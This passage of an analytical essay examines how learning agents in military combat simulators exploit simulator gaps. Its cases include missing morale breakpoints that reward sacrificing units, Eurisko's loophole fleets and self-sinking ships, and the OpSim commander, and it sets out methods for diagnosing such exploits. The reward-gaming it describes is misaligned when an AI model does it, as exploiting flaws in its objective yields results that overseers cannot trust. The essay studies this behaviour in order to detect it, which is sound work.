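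Most forces quit much sooner. Robert McQuie, an analyst at the US Army's Concepts Analysis Agency, studied 80 engagements fought between 1941 and 1982. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Battle Outcomes* (2017), which summarises his 1987 article, most of the forces that quit had lost less than 10 percent in the battle. Many simulations, by contrast, stopped a battle at 15 to 30 percent losses a day. For 52 of the engagements, McQuie tabulated why a force had abandoned its attack or defence:

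| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Envelopment, encirclement or penetration | 33% |
| A neighbouring friendly unit withdrew | 13% |
| No reserves left | 12% |
| Casualties or equipment losses | 10% |
| Surprise by the enemy | 8% |
| Enemy took key terrain | 6% |
| Truce or surrender | 6% |
| Other reasons | 12% |

The table suggests that a simulator which counts only losses already suffered will miss most decisions to quit. It doesn't show that losses are unimportant, because the reasons overlap: a commander who escapes an encirclement is usually trying to avoid the casualties that would follow. The exact shares are also uncertain, since ten percent of 52 engagements is only about five.

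Even the moment when a unit breaks is hard to establish. In an account of Clark's work, the Dupuy Institute explains that an order to withdraw may come hours after a unit has collapsed, or when the unit could have held for much longer.

### Plans that spend troops freely

Without breakpoints, attackers never lose the will to fight. If the score depends only on whether the agent takes a hill, taking it with three soldiers left earns the same score as taking it with ninety, so the agent has no reason to call off an attack because of heavy casualties.

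A learning agent can use units as bait. Suppose a win is worth 100 points, and sending a platoon of 30 forward to die raises the chance of winning from 60 to 75 percent. The sacrifice adds 15 points to the expected score, so a well-trained agent makes it every time. A real platoon might refuse the order. If it obeyed, soldiers who watched might fight less willingly the next day.

An agent won't waste every unit, because a dead platoon can't fight later. It is most likely to waste units that have no further use, so the waste gets worse near the end of a run, when the agent already gains by using up everything it has left.

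The same omission removes the reward for several sound tactics. If 100 attackers surround 80 soldiers who fight to the end, the attackers lose 40 of their own, as many as in a frontal attack, and marching around the enemy takes time. They lose hardly anyone if the 80 surrender once surrounded. An agent that trains only against enemies who never surrender has no reason to learn encirclement, although encirclement was part of the most common reason for quitting in McQuie's table.

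Shock also loses its value. Suppose 100 attackers need five minutes to cross open ground, and each of 50 defenders hits one attacker every ten minutes. The attackers lose 25. A barrage that kills two defenders beforehand saves one attacker. If it also keeps four in five of the surviving defenders in cover during the crossing, the attackers lose only about 5. In a simulator without suppression, the barrage saves one attacker instead of about twenty, so the agent will probably use its shells elsewhere.

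In a simulator where troops never tire, resting them only weakens the force. Under Lanchester's square law, keeping a third of the force out of the line to sleep cuts its strength to (2/3)², or 44 percent, of the full value.

These are all derived exploits. The closest historical case involves a search program that was willing to lose half its fleet.

### Eurisko's fleets

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote the program Eurisko to invent concepts and rules of thumb and keep the useful ones. *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper, describes how the program designed fleets for Trillion Credit Squadron, a space naval wargame in the Traveller series. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on up to 100 ships, with about 50 design choices for each ship.

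Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand, along with a starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, ran simulated battles between versions and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, puts the number of battles at about 10,000. Lenat checked the results every morning, removing rules he thought wrong and rewarding those he liked. He credited himself with 60 percent of the eventual win and the program with 40 percent.

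Eurisko's fleet, which won the national tournament in July 1981, had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most opponents had about twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had used a linear program that also recommended about twenty giant ships. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost 5. By the end, Eurisko had lost about 50 ships and the enemy all 20. Eurisko's losses did not carry over, because the tournament restored the winner's fleet in full before the next round.

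Missing breakpoints did not decide that battle. After the first exchange, Eurisko had lost 16 percent of its ships and the enemy 25 percent, so if both sides had withdrawn at 20 percent losses, the enemy would have left first. The free restoration probably mattered more. At the same loss rates, Eurisko's 46 or so surviving ships would have lost to a fresh fleet of twenty. But a conventional winner would also have reached the second round damaged, so Eurisko might still have won the tournament without restoration.

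Other features of the design were plainly exploits. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. The fleet also included a tiny ship so agile that ordinary weapons couldn't hit it. If Eurisko was losing, this ship could defend alone while the others withdrew, repaired themselves and started the battle again. Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, who surrendered without fighting. Lenat calls such discoveries "unrealistic loopholes" and says that few of them would apply to real ships. People could also find such designs, as the runner-up had a similar but less extreme fleet.

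The organisers then banned repairs and changed other rules. Eurisko won again in 1982, this time with a fleet made up mostly of very fast, unarmoured ships.

In *How David Beats Goliath*, Gladwell (2009) quotes Lenat as saying that the new rules in 1982 took account of a fleet's agility, and that Eurisko had its damaged ships sink themselves to raise it again. If a fleet were only as agile as its slowest ship, nine ships rated 6 and one damaged ship rated 1 would make a fleet rated 1. Sinking the damaged ship would restore the rating to 6, with no penalty for the simulated crew's deaths.

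Lenat does not mention the self-sinking ships in his 1983 description of the two fleets, and neither does Johnson. Gladwell also quotes Lenat as saying that the 1981 ships had no defence at all, whereas the 1983 paper lists heavy armour as one of their main features. This error makes the rest of the recollection, which came more than 25 years later, less reliable. The documents that could settle the matter are hard to find. *Hobby Pages* (2025), a blog that reproduces the 1981 fleet, reports a failed search for the 1982 one, and Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox report that Eurisko's code was not public during Lenat's lifetime. The report of self-sinking ships is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. The evidence for the 1981 fleet is better, although most of it comes from the man who entered it.

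### Do uncrewed systems need a breakpoint?

Drones don't panic, tire or refuse orders, so a simulator without breakpoints may model drones correctly. If so, 61 drones that drive off 100 soldiers have a real advantage, and sacrificing ten of them as bait may be good tactics.

This is a strong argument about the machines, but people still operate, supply and command them. Suppose the 80 Red fighters in the earlier example are drones, controlled by eight teams with ten drones each. Shells land nearby, and two teams move without losing anyone, which takes 20 drones out of the fight. The remaining 60 are just enough to draw against 100 soldiers with a breakpoint of 20 percent. If a third team moves, Red loses. A simulator that models only the drones would leave this out, and an agent trained on it would have no reason to protect its own operators or attack the enemy's.

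Drones that choose their own targets would depend less on operators, but somebody would still have to arm, repair and transport them. If drivers refuse to use a road under fire, the drones at the front soon run out of batteries and ammunition.

Commanders also withdraw for reasons other than fear. Most of the reasons in McQuie's table, including encirclement, a neighbour's retreat and a lack of reserves, would apply to a force of machines. A commander would probably accept heavier losses of drones than of soldiers, so the breakpoint should be higher for drones, but the simulator still needs one. If the enemy has soldiers, their suppression and surrender still matter just as much.

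### Adding morale to the simulator

The quickest repair is a fixed loss threshold. A poster in the forum thread *Is anyone familiar with the term breakpoints* (2018) gives figures that they attribute to US Army doctrine. A unit counts as suppressed at 3 percent losses, neutralised at 10 percent and destroyed at 30 percent. The poster adds that the origin of the numbers is unknown.

A fixed threshold gives an agent something new to exploit. If a platoon of 20 breaks at 20 percent losses, the survivors fight as well as before after three losses and stop at the fourth. An agent will learn to inflict exactly four losses on each enemy platoon and then switch targets. If the simulator lets units merge, the agent can also combine a platoon that is down to 16 soldiers with a fresh one. The merged unit keeps fighting because it has 36 of 40 soldiers, a loss of only 10 percent. Fixed withdrawal thresholds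 also helped produce the battles described earlier in which one extra soldier made Red lose.

Drawing each breakpoint at random from a break curve avoids a single fixed threshold, but the designer still needs the right curve. Each side's decision to break also still depends only on its own losses, whereas Helmbold points out that real commanders compare their situation with the enemy's throughout a battle.

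A designer could instead write rules based on McQuie's reasons, so that a surrounded company surrenders. But the program then needs a definition of "surrounded". If one enemy vehicle on each side is enough, an agent can capture a company with four trucks. *Analysis of unit breakpoints in land combat* (Adkins, 1975) treats withdrawal as a rational decision by the commander of an infantry company. Such a model could take the wider situation into account, but it does not cover a unit that collapses before any order arrives.

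Some large models adjusted fighting quality directly. Davis and colleagues describe the RAND Strategy Assessment System, which in the 1980s could represent poor fighting performance by some forces and the effect of training time on reserves. Such adjustments can decide a battle. Suppose an analyst judges that 130 enemy soldiers will each fight half as well as one of the agent's 100. Under the square law, the enemy's strength is 0.5 × 130² = 8,450 against the agent's 10,000, so the agent attacks and wins in the simulation. If the enemy soldiers really fight 70 percent as well, their strength is 11,830 and the attack fails. An optimizer will favour plans against whichever enemy the analyst has underrated most.

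### Writing doctrine into the reward

Designers can also leave the simulated troops as they are and penalize the agent for losses. If the penalty is c points per soldier lost, the bait plan scores 15 − 30c, so the agent drops it when c is above 0.5. If c is above 2.4, even an ordinary attack that wins 60 percent of the time and loses 25 soldiers scores less than not attacking. The penalty is also the same whether 30 soldiers are lost across a battle or deliberately sent to their deaths, although their comrades would see the two differently.

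Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2023), from Airbus and the German armed forces, tried a more flexible version in *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent*. They trained an agent to command up to ten companies in a simulator called ReLeGSim. An operator can state a priority in words, such as attacking as quickly as possible or losing as few troops as possible. Each priority has its own reward during training, and the agent receives the instruction together with its observations.

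After training, the same policy moved its companies differently under the two priorities. The team says that keeping losses low was the better strategy in most cases, which suggests that careless sacrifice did not help in that simulator. An agent trained with three priorities learned more slowly at first than one trained with a single priority, but later outperformed it. The published comparison of the two priorities shows how the companies moved, which is evidence that the priority changed their behaviour, but it does not show how many soldiers the cautious priority saved.

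An instruction of this kind changes the commander's goal but doesn't affect what the troops are willing to do. ReLeGSim's agent writes its orders with about twenty words and symbols, including "attack", "move" and "observe". It can order a retreat by moving a company back, but it has no word for surrender. In any simulator without breakpoints, an agent told to hurry can order a hopeless attack and every unit will obey. The enemy won't give up either, however much pressure it is under.

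Möbius and colleagues acknowledge that frequent changes of priority can also prevent an agent from learning a coherent policy. For fixed limits such as no-go areas, they consider it especially necessary to change the simulator as well as the reward. A penalty alone leaves the forbidden action available, and an agent will take it whenever the expected gain exceeds the penalty.

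## Telling an exploit from a discovery

A strange plan may win in a combat simulator because nobody had thought of it or because the simulator leaves out whatever would defeat it. Designers need to find out which before they forbid the plan. Park, Logie and colleagues (2022), in *Peering Through the Fog of War*, hope that learning agents can surprise military commanders the way AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, surprised experts in 2016. Expert commentators first took one of its moves against the champion Lee Sedol for a mistake, but the move turned out to be strong. AlphaGo had trained on the real rules of go, so nobody had to ask whether the move would work outside the simulator, as designers must with a combat plan.

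How odd a plan looks is a poor guide to whether it is an exploit. Massing every tank against one flank is textbook tactics, yet in a given simulator it may win only because the model ignores crowding. A manoeuvre that no pilot would fly may still be sound. A staff that trusts an exploit may lose a battle, and if it dismisses a real discovery, an enemy may later use that discovery against it.

### Finding the rule behind a plan

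The first step is to inspect the agent's behaviour, because a score doesn't show how the agent earned it. *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, a NATO conference paper by Chance, Pender and colleagues, describes a British project to predict enemy plans. The project's agent commanded a Red force that had to destroy eight Blue armoured units before Blue captured two bridges. It won 91 percent of its test campaigns, compared with 27 percent for a human-written plan.

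The team then built a tool for replaying battles and a heatmap of where each unit spent its time. The heatmap showed Red fighters gathering in the southwest, where they shot down a Blue aircraft sent to destroy a satellite ground station that Red needed for its periodic view of the whole battlefield. In the replays, the aircraft that attack air defences waited at the maximum range of Blue's missiles until the whole group was in place, then attacked together.

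Inspecting an agent's behaviour is occasionally enough to identify an exploit, as when tanks cross ground that real tanks could not. Usually, though, inspection doesn't show why the behaviour works, and people can think up a military reason for almost anything that wins.

The next step is to identify the rule that the plan depends on. Protecting the ground station depends on a realistic rule, that satellite reports need a station to receive them. Waiting at the edge of missile range probably depends on two simplifications in the team's simulator, RET. Each weapon has a fixed maximum range in every direction, so an aircraft just outside it is safe. RET also leaves out fuel, so waiting burns none, although it still incurs a small reward penalty and gives Blue more time to reach the bridges. Fixed weapon ranges should encourage this waiting, and here a trained agent does it. It is still only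 a candidate exploit, since real aircraft also gather out of range before a joint attack.

Some simulators make the rule easier to find. PyReason, which runs a game as a set of logical rules, can print every rule it applied and when it applied it. Mukherji, Parkar and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Semantic Non-Markovian Simulation Proxy for Reinforcement Learning*, used this record to work out why an agent hid behind mountains instead of trying to win. The agent lost 400 points for being shot and gained only 250 for winning. Halving the penalty produced more balanced play, so the fault lay in the reward rather than in the simulated mountains. But such a record can list only the rules a simulator has. If a simulator doesn't model fuel, someone who knows real operations has to notice that it is missing.

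The experimenter then changes only the suspected rule, keeps the policy frozen and reruns both the agent and a comparison plan. Changing one rule at a time shows which one matters, but it can miss two gaps when fixing either one alone has little effect. Suppose a column advances safely because it needs no fuel and because the scripted enemy never raids roads. Adding a need for fuel changes little if nobody attacks the supply trucks, and adding raids changes little if the column needs no trucks. Only a run with both changes shows how much the plan depends on free supplies. Testing every combination of five suspected rules takes 32 versions of the simulator.

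A frozen policy can also fail in the repaired simulator because the repair creates situations that were absent from its training. To tell a bad tactic from a brittle agent, the experimenter can script the tactic and run it in the repaired simulator, or train a new agent there and see whether it arrives at the same plan.

All this requires access to the simulator, which outsiders rarely have. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) tabulates 22 studies, of which only six have open-source code and half model no radar. One study in the survey claims to go beyond the classic fighter manoeuvres, but it used a closed simulator, WUKONG, so independent researchers can't change a rule and check whether the new tactics survive.

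### Random seeds, second simulators and physical tests

One rerun proves little in a stochastic simulator. The experimenter wants to know how much of the agent's advantage the repair removed:

(agent before − script before) − (agent after − script after)

Each of the four win rates has its own sampling error. With 100 battles for each and win rates near 50 percent, the standard error of the result is 10 percentage points, so a real change of 15 points could easily go unnoticed. With 1,000 battles for each, the standard error falls to about 3 points. Running more seeds reduces this error but doesn't correct a rule that is wrong in every battle.

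A second simulator can expose gaps that nobody has thought to name, provided that its simplifications differ from those of the first. Mukherji and colleagues built the same small game in PyReason, StarCraft II and AFSIM. Two teams on a grid of 64 squares, with mountains in the way, each tried to reach the other's base. The team trained policies in PyReason and had them play 500 games in each program:

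| Policy | Wins in PyReason | Wins in StarCraft II | Wins in AFSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent per team, partly trained | 43.0% | 42.8% | 44.0% |
| One agent per team, further trained | 97.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Five agents per team | 79.4% | 78.8% | 79.0% |

The agreement shows that a policy can move between programs and keep working, which is useful because PyReason ran up to about a thousand times faster. It is little evidence of fidelity, because the team gave all three programs the same rules. If those rules wrongly made a mountain impassable, all three programs shared the error. Mukherji and colleagues call the result portability and distinguish it from transfer to a different task. They attribute the small differences to randomness in the policies. But if the games were independent, chance would rarely produce the gap in the middle row, where the agent lost 12 games in PyReason and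 none in either of the other programs. The three versions may therefore not have been quite identical.

Chance and colleagues also used two simulators, but ran a different battle in each. Their second agent won 85 percent of its tests defending a coast in Command, but that result isn't evidence about the air attack in RET. Rebuilding the air attack in Command, which models sensors and combat in more detail, would be a better check. RAND's run of an AFGYM agent in AFSIM was closer to this kind of test, but it was a single demonstration.

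A plan that wins in one simulator and loses in another depends on something that differs between them. The experimenter still has to find out which simulator is right, since the more detailed one may have worse data. A plan that wins in both may rely on both leaving out the same factor, such as morale.

Physical tests don't depend on the simulator's assumptions, but they only cover the parts of a battle that people can safely reproduce. An army can drive a tank company along the planned route, time a reload or measure how far away a radar detects an aircraft, but it can't stage a battle to find out how many soldiers would run away.

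### The OpSim commander

*On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* describes an agent trained to command the Blue force in OpSim, a simulator that helps staffs compare plans. The agent fought TigerClaw, the attack across a dry riverbed. During training, 39 parallel workers ran 212,000 simulated battles in 44 hours. The paper then compares the frozen policy's results in 100 test battles with those of a rule-based commander that military experts wrote from doctrine.

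When a learned commander replaced the rule-based one, average Blue losses fell from about 4 units to 0.4, and average Red losses rose from 5.4 to 8.4. The number of Red units destroyed for each Blue unit lost rose from 1.35 to 21. The learned commander achieved this by fighting only with its most lethal ground units, companies with Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles, and by keeping vulnerable units out of combat.

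The tenfold fall in losses could be the result of good tactics. A commander who sends scouts against tanks will lose the scouts, and the rule-based commander may have been poor at choosing which units to commit. Luck is unlikely over 100 battles. An exploit is also possible, because 21 to 1 is an extraordinary ratio for an attack across an obstacle, and the same team had already caught an agent driving armour over impassable terrain.

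The reward gives another reason for doubt. The agent gained 1 point for each enemy unit destroyed and 0.5 for each one damaged, and lost the same amounts for its own units. At every step it also lost 0.01 points per kilometre from its goal. The reward didn't penalize fuel or ammunition use, although the agent could observe how much it had used. OpSim normally ranks plans by fuel and ammunition use, along with casualties and lost equipment. Comparing the two commanders on these usual criteria would therefore be a useful check, and it would need no new rules.

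It is hard to tell how the agent weighed losses against distance. In the version of the battle Park and colleagues describe, Red has 13 units. If each unit counted once for damage and once for destruction, together they would be worth at most 19.5 points, but Blue's average training reward was 195. The program must have counted some events more than once, perhaps for each vehicle or at each step.

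Several reruns would help settle whether the tactic is sound:

| Rerun | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Record every cell that Blue's vehicles enter and compare the routes with an independent map | Whether armour crossed where no crossing exists |
| Stop vehicles that run out of fuel or shells, and supply them with trucks that Red can attack | Whether the tactic needs free supplies |
| Reduce the Abrams's and Bradley's probability of kill by 10, 20 and 30 percent | Whether it needs optimistic weapon data |
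| Have Red drive round the armour and attack the units held back | Whether it needs a Red force that leaves them alone |
| Delay or drop some of the reports that reach the Blue commander | Whether it needs perfect communication |
| Make the rule-based commander hold back the same units | Whether the choice of units explains the gain |

The last rerun shows whether the tactic works without the agent. If the rule-based commander's losses also fall to about 0.4, the lesson is simple, and officers can judge it for themselves. If they stay near 4, the advantage came from how the agent moved its vehicles, and "use the most lethal units" misdescribes what it learned.

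The fuel test has to change the simulator, because a frozen policy no longer learns from rewards and a fuel penalty in the reward would not affect it. The penalty would affect a newly trained agent, and that experiment would show whether a commander who wants to save fuel would still prefer the tactic.

Computing time is not a major obstacle. At the speed of the original training, running 1,000 battles for each commander under eight conditions would take a little over three hours. Writing and checking the new rules would take longer.

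Park and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, later trained a new agent with a revised reward and different observations over about a million battles. After 30,000 battles it had learned to attack with Apache helicopters, and after 420,000 it was also calling in artillery. By 950,000 it was sending an armour company along a northern route to avoid detection and destroy Red's artillery. In ten test runs it destroyed the whole Red force while most Blue units remained fully capable.

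Both agents relied on their most lethal units, so that preference does not seem to depend on one exact reward. But the later plan also used helicopters and artillery, which shows that OpSim allowed other strong plans besides fighting with tanks and infantry vehicles alone. The earlier agent may have stopped at that plan only because its training run was shorter. The later study did not vary the terrain or equipment and left supplies out of the agent's goals, so it closed none of the suspected gaps. It also added one, because the northern route depends on how OpSim models detection. It is still undecided whether the original tactic is an exploit.

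### Unfamiliar manoeuvres in a real aircraft

A project called Have Remy tested strange behaviour from simulation in real flight. In 2025, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced development arm, on agents that evade missiles. According to Aerospace America, Lockheed Martin built dozens of agents and trained them in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions. The idea was that an agent that copes with many versions of the physics should also cope with the real one.

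The best agents moved on to more detailed simulations. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that the project used a high-fidelity F-16 simulator and a Skunk Works engine called Supermassive. At least five agents then flew the X-62A on about six flights. The crew took off, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control. The missile was simulated, as Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) also reports.

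Most of the manoeuvres, such as weaving or rolling upside down and pulling, were familiar to the pilots. In one of the unfamiliar ones, the aircraft turned left by banking right and pushing, which lifted the crew out of their seats, and then dived.

There may be a physical reason for this. Pulling on the stick accelerates an aircraft towards its canopy, and pushing accelerates it the opposite way. To go down and to the left at 45 degrees, a pilot would normally roll 135 degrees left and pull. Rolling 45 degrees right and pushing gives the same direction after a third of the roll, so the turn can begin sooner. But the turn is weaker, because an F-16 can pull about 9 g and push only about 3. Pilots dislike negative g because it forces blood into the head, but an uncrewed aircraft would not have that problem. The manoeuvre might therefore be a good way to evade a missile that is very close,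 or it might be a poor use of the aircraft's ability to turn.

The flights measured only how well the agents transferred from simulation to real flight. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* reports more than 100 test points and describes the transfer as robust. Participants told Aerospace America that this transfer was the project's purpose and that it had succeeded. They did not set out to show that the agents could evade every missile, since escape was impossible in some scenarios, and the published accounts give no evasion rate.

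Have Remy is good evidence that agents trained on varied, simplified physics can control a real fighter, and that pilots should not reject a manoeuvre just because it is unfamiliar. It is not evidence that the unfamiliar manoeuvres would defeat a real missile. If the simulated missile reacts too slowly to a sudden push, the manoeuvre exploits that error, and flying it in a real aircraft only repeats the exploit. The engineers could investigate by running both the agents and pilots' usual evasive manoeuvres against several missile models with different guidance.

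The X-62A's later intercepts with an infrared sensor tested sensing and pursuit, but not the missile model behind Have Remy's manoeuvres.

### Looking for exploits on purpose

DARPA's Gamebreaker programme, announced in 2020, set out to find unfair advantages in strategy games. Breaking Defense's *DARPA Wants Wargame AI To Never Fight Fair* describes a $1 million contract under which Northrop Grumman, a defence company, would search Command for "broken states", situations that give one player an unexpected advantage. Nextgov's *For the Military, Destroying the Earth in Games May Help to Save* adds that DARPA chose nine teams. Each picked two commercial games and would test whether a program that unbalanced the first could unbalance the second without being changed.

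This tests whether the search method works on more than one game, but not whether a particular tactic is sound, because the program may find a different trick in each game. A broken state can be a programming fault, a fidelity gap or a real military advantage, so everything the program finds would still need to go through the diagnostic steps. Both articles date from the start of the programme and describe its aims, not its results.

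Nextgov columnist John Breeden doubted that a general game-breaking program was possible, because players quickly find flaws in commercial games and developers fix them. His example was the Zerg rush in StarCraft II, an early attack with many cheap troops, which often won until opponents learned to counter it. His argument is weaker for military simulators, where a fault can survive much longer because there are far fewer users and not all of them are trying to win by any means the program allows.

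A designer could make the search more efficient by rewarding an agent for surprise. In the coastal battle, Chance and colleagues added a "curiosity" reward, which was larger when the next state of the game differed more from a neural network's prediction. Agents given both this reward and the ordinary one won more often than agents given either alone. Simulator faults are often surprising, so curiosity should help to find them. The team had to discourage this by giving no reward when a unit tried to enter inaccessible terrain, such as a ship moving onto land. Someone testing the simulator would leave the reward in place.

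Ordinary training can also reveal faults, as it did when armour crossed impassable terrain. Park and colleagues report that training helped them find unexpected behaviour in OpSim too, though they don't list the faults.

### Why a repair can move the exploit

Repairing a flaw lowers the score of the plans that use it. The optimizer then picks whichever plan now scores highest, and this may rely on another flaw. Suppose three plans are available:

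| Plan | Real value | Original score | Score after repairing flaw A | Score after repairing A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses flaw A | 20 | 90 | 20 | 20 |
| Uses flaw B | 10 | 80 | 80 | 10 |
| Uses no flaw | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The agent first chooses a plan whose real value is 20. After one repair, the simulator is more accurate, but the agent chooses a worse plan, with a real value of 10. It chooses the sound plan only after the second repair. A designer who stopped after one repair would see a slightly lower simulated score and might conclude that the result had become realistic.

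A repair can also create a new flaw. If a designer adds fuel trucks but forgets to let the enemy damage them, the agent may park them in front of its tanks as shields. In the hide-and-seek experiment, walls stopped agents from running away forever, but agents then pushed ramps through those walls.

Changes to the reward have similar side effects. Mukherji and colleagues penalized agents for trying to shoot without ammunition, but when the penalty was large the agents avoided shooting altogether, so the team reduced it to 10 points. Blocking the impossible shot in the simulator would remove the need to tune the penalty.

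After each repair, a team has to train a new agent to find the next exploit. For OpSim, five rounds of 44 hours would take about nine days. For Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight entry, Pierron and Lahire report nearly a month of training for the manoeuvring policies and up to a week for the network that chose among them. Few teams could run many rounds at that speed, so a fast simulator has an advantage that partly makes up for its cruder rules.

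### Trusting the plan or using it to test the simulator

There are strong reasons not to trust learned plans. Training favors plans that exploit the simulator's errors, people often notice an exploit only if they watch the battles, and fixing one exploit can lead to another. A plan that has passed five tests may still depend on a gap that none of them checked. This matters even if a team only wants to predict enemy plans, because Blue could commit its reserves to guarding against an attack that would never work.

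A high score alone is not enough reason to trust a learned plan, but it doesn't follow that every learned plan is bad. Human planners also rely on false assumptions, and officers who practise in a simulator can learn to rely on its flaws. But experimenters can freeze a learned policy and rerun it thousands of times. If the plan keeps its advantage when they change the rules it most plausibly depends on, it deserves more confidence than its original score could justify.

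Using agents to find faults requires much less trust. If an agent drives a tank through a wall, engineers can inspect and repair the wall without judging whether the agent's plan is sound. The search is also fast, since 212,000 battles in two days is far more than human testers could play.

But an agent exploits only the faults that help it. If a simulator wrongly closes a bridge, the agent takes another route, which may look sensible. If the simulator lets scouts see less than they should, the agent stops using them. Testers therefore need to examine the options an agent never takes as well as the ones it favours. In OpSim, that means asking whether the vulnerable units stayed out of the fight because of good tactics or because the simulator gave them nothing useful to do.
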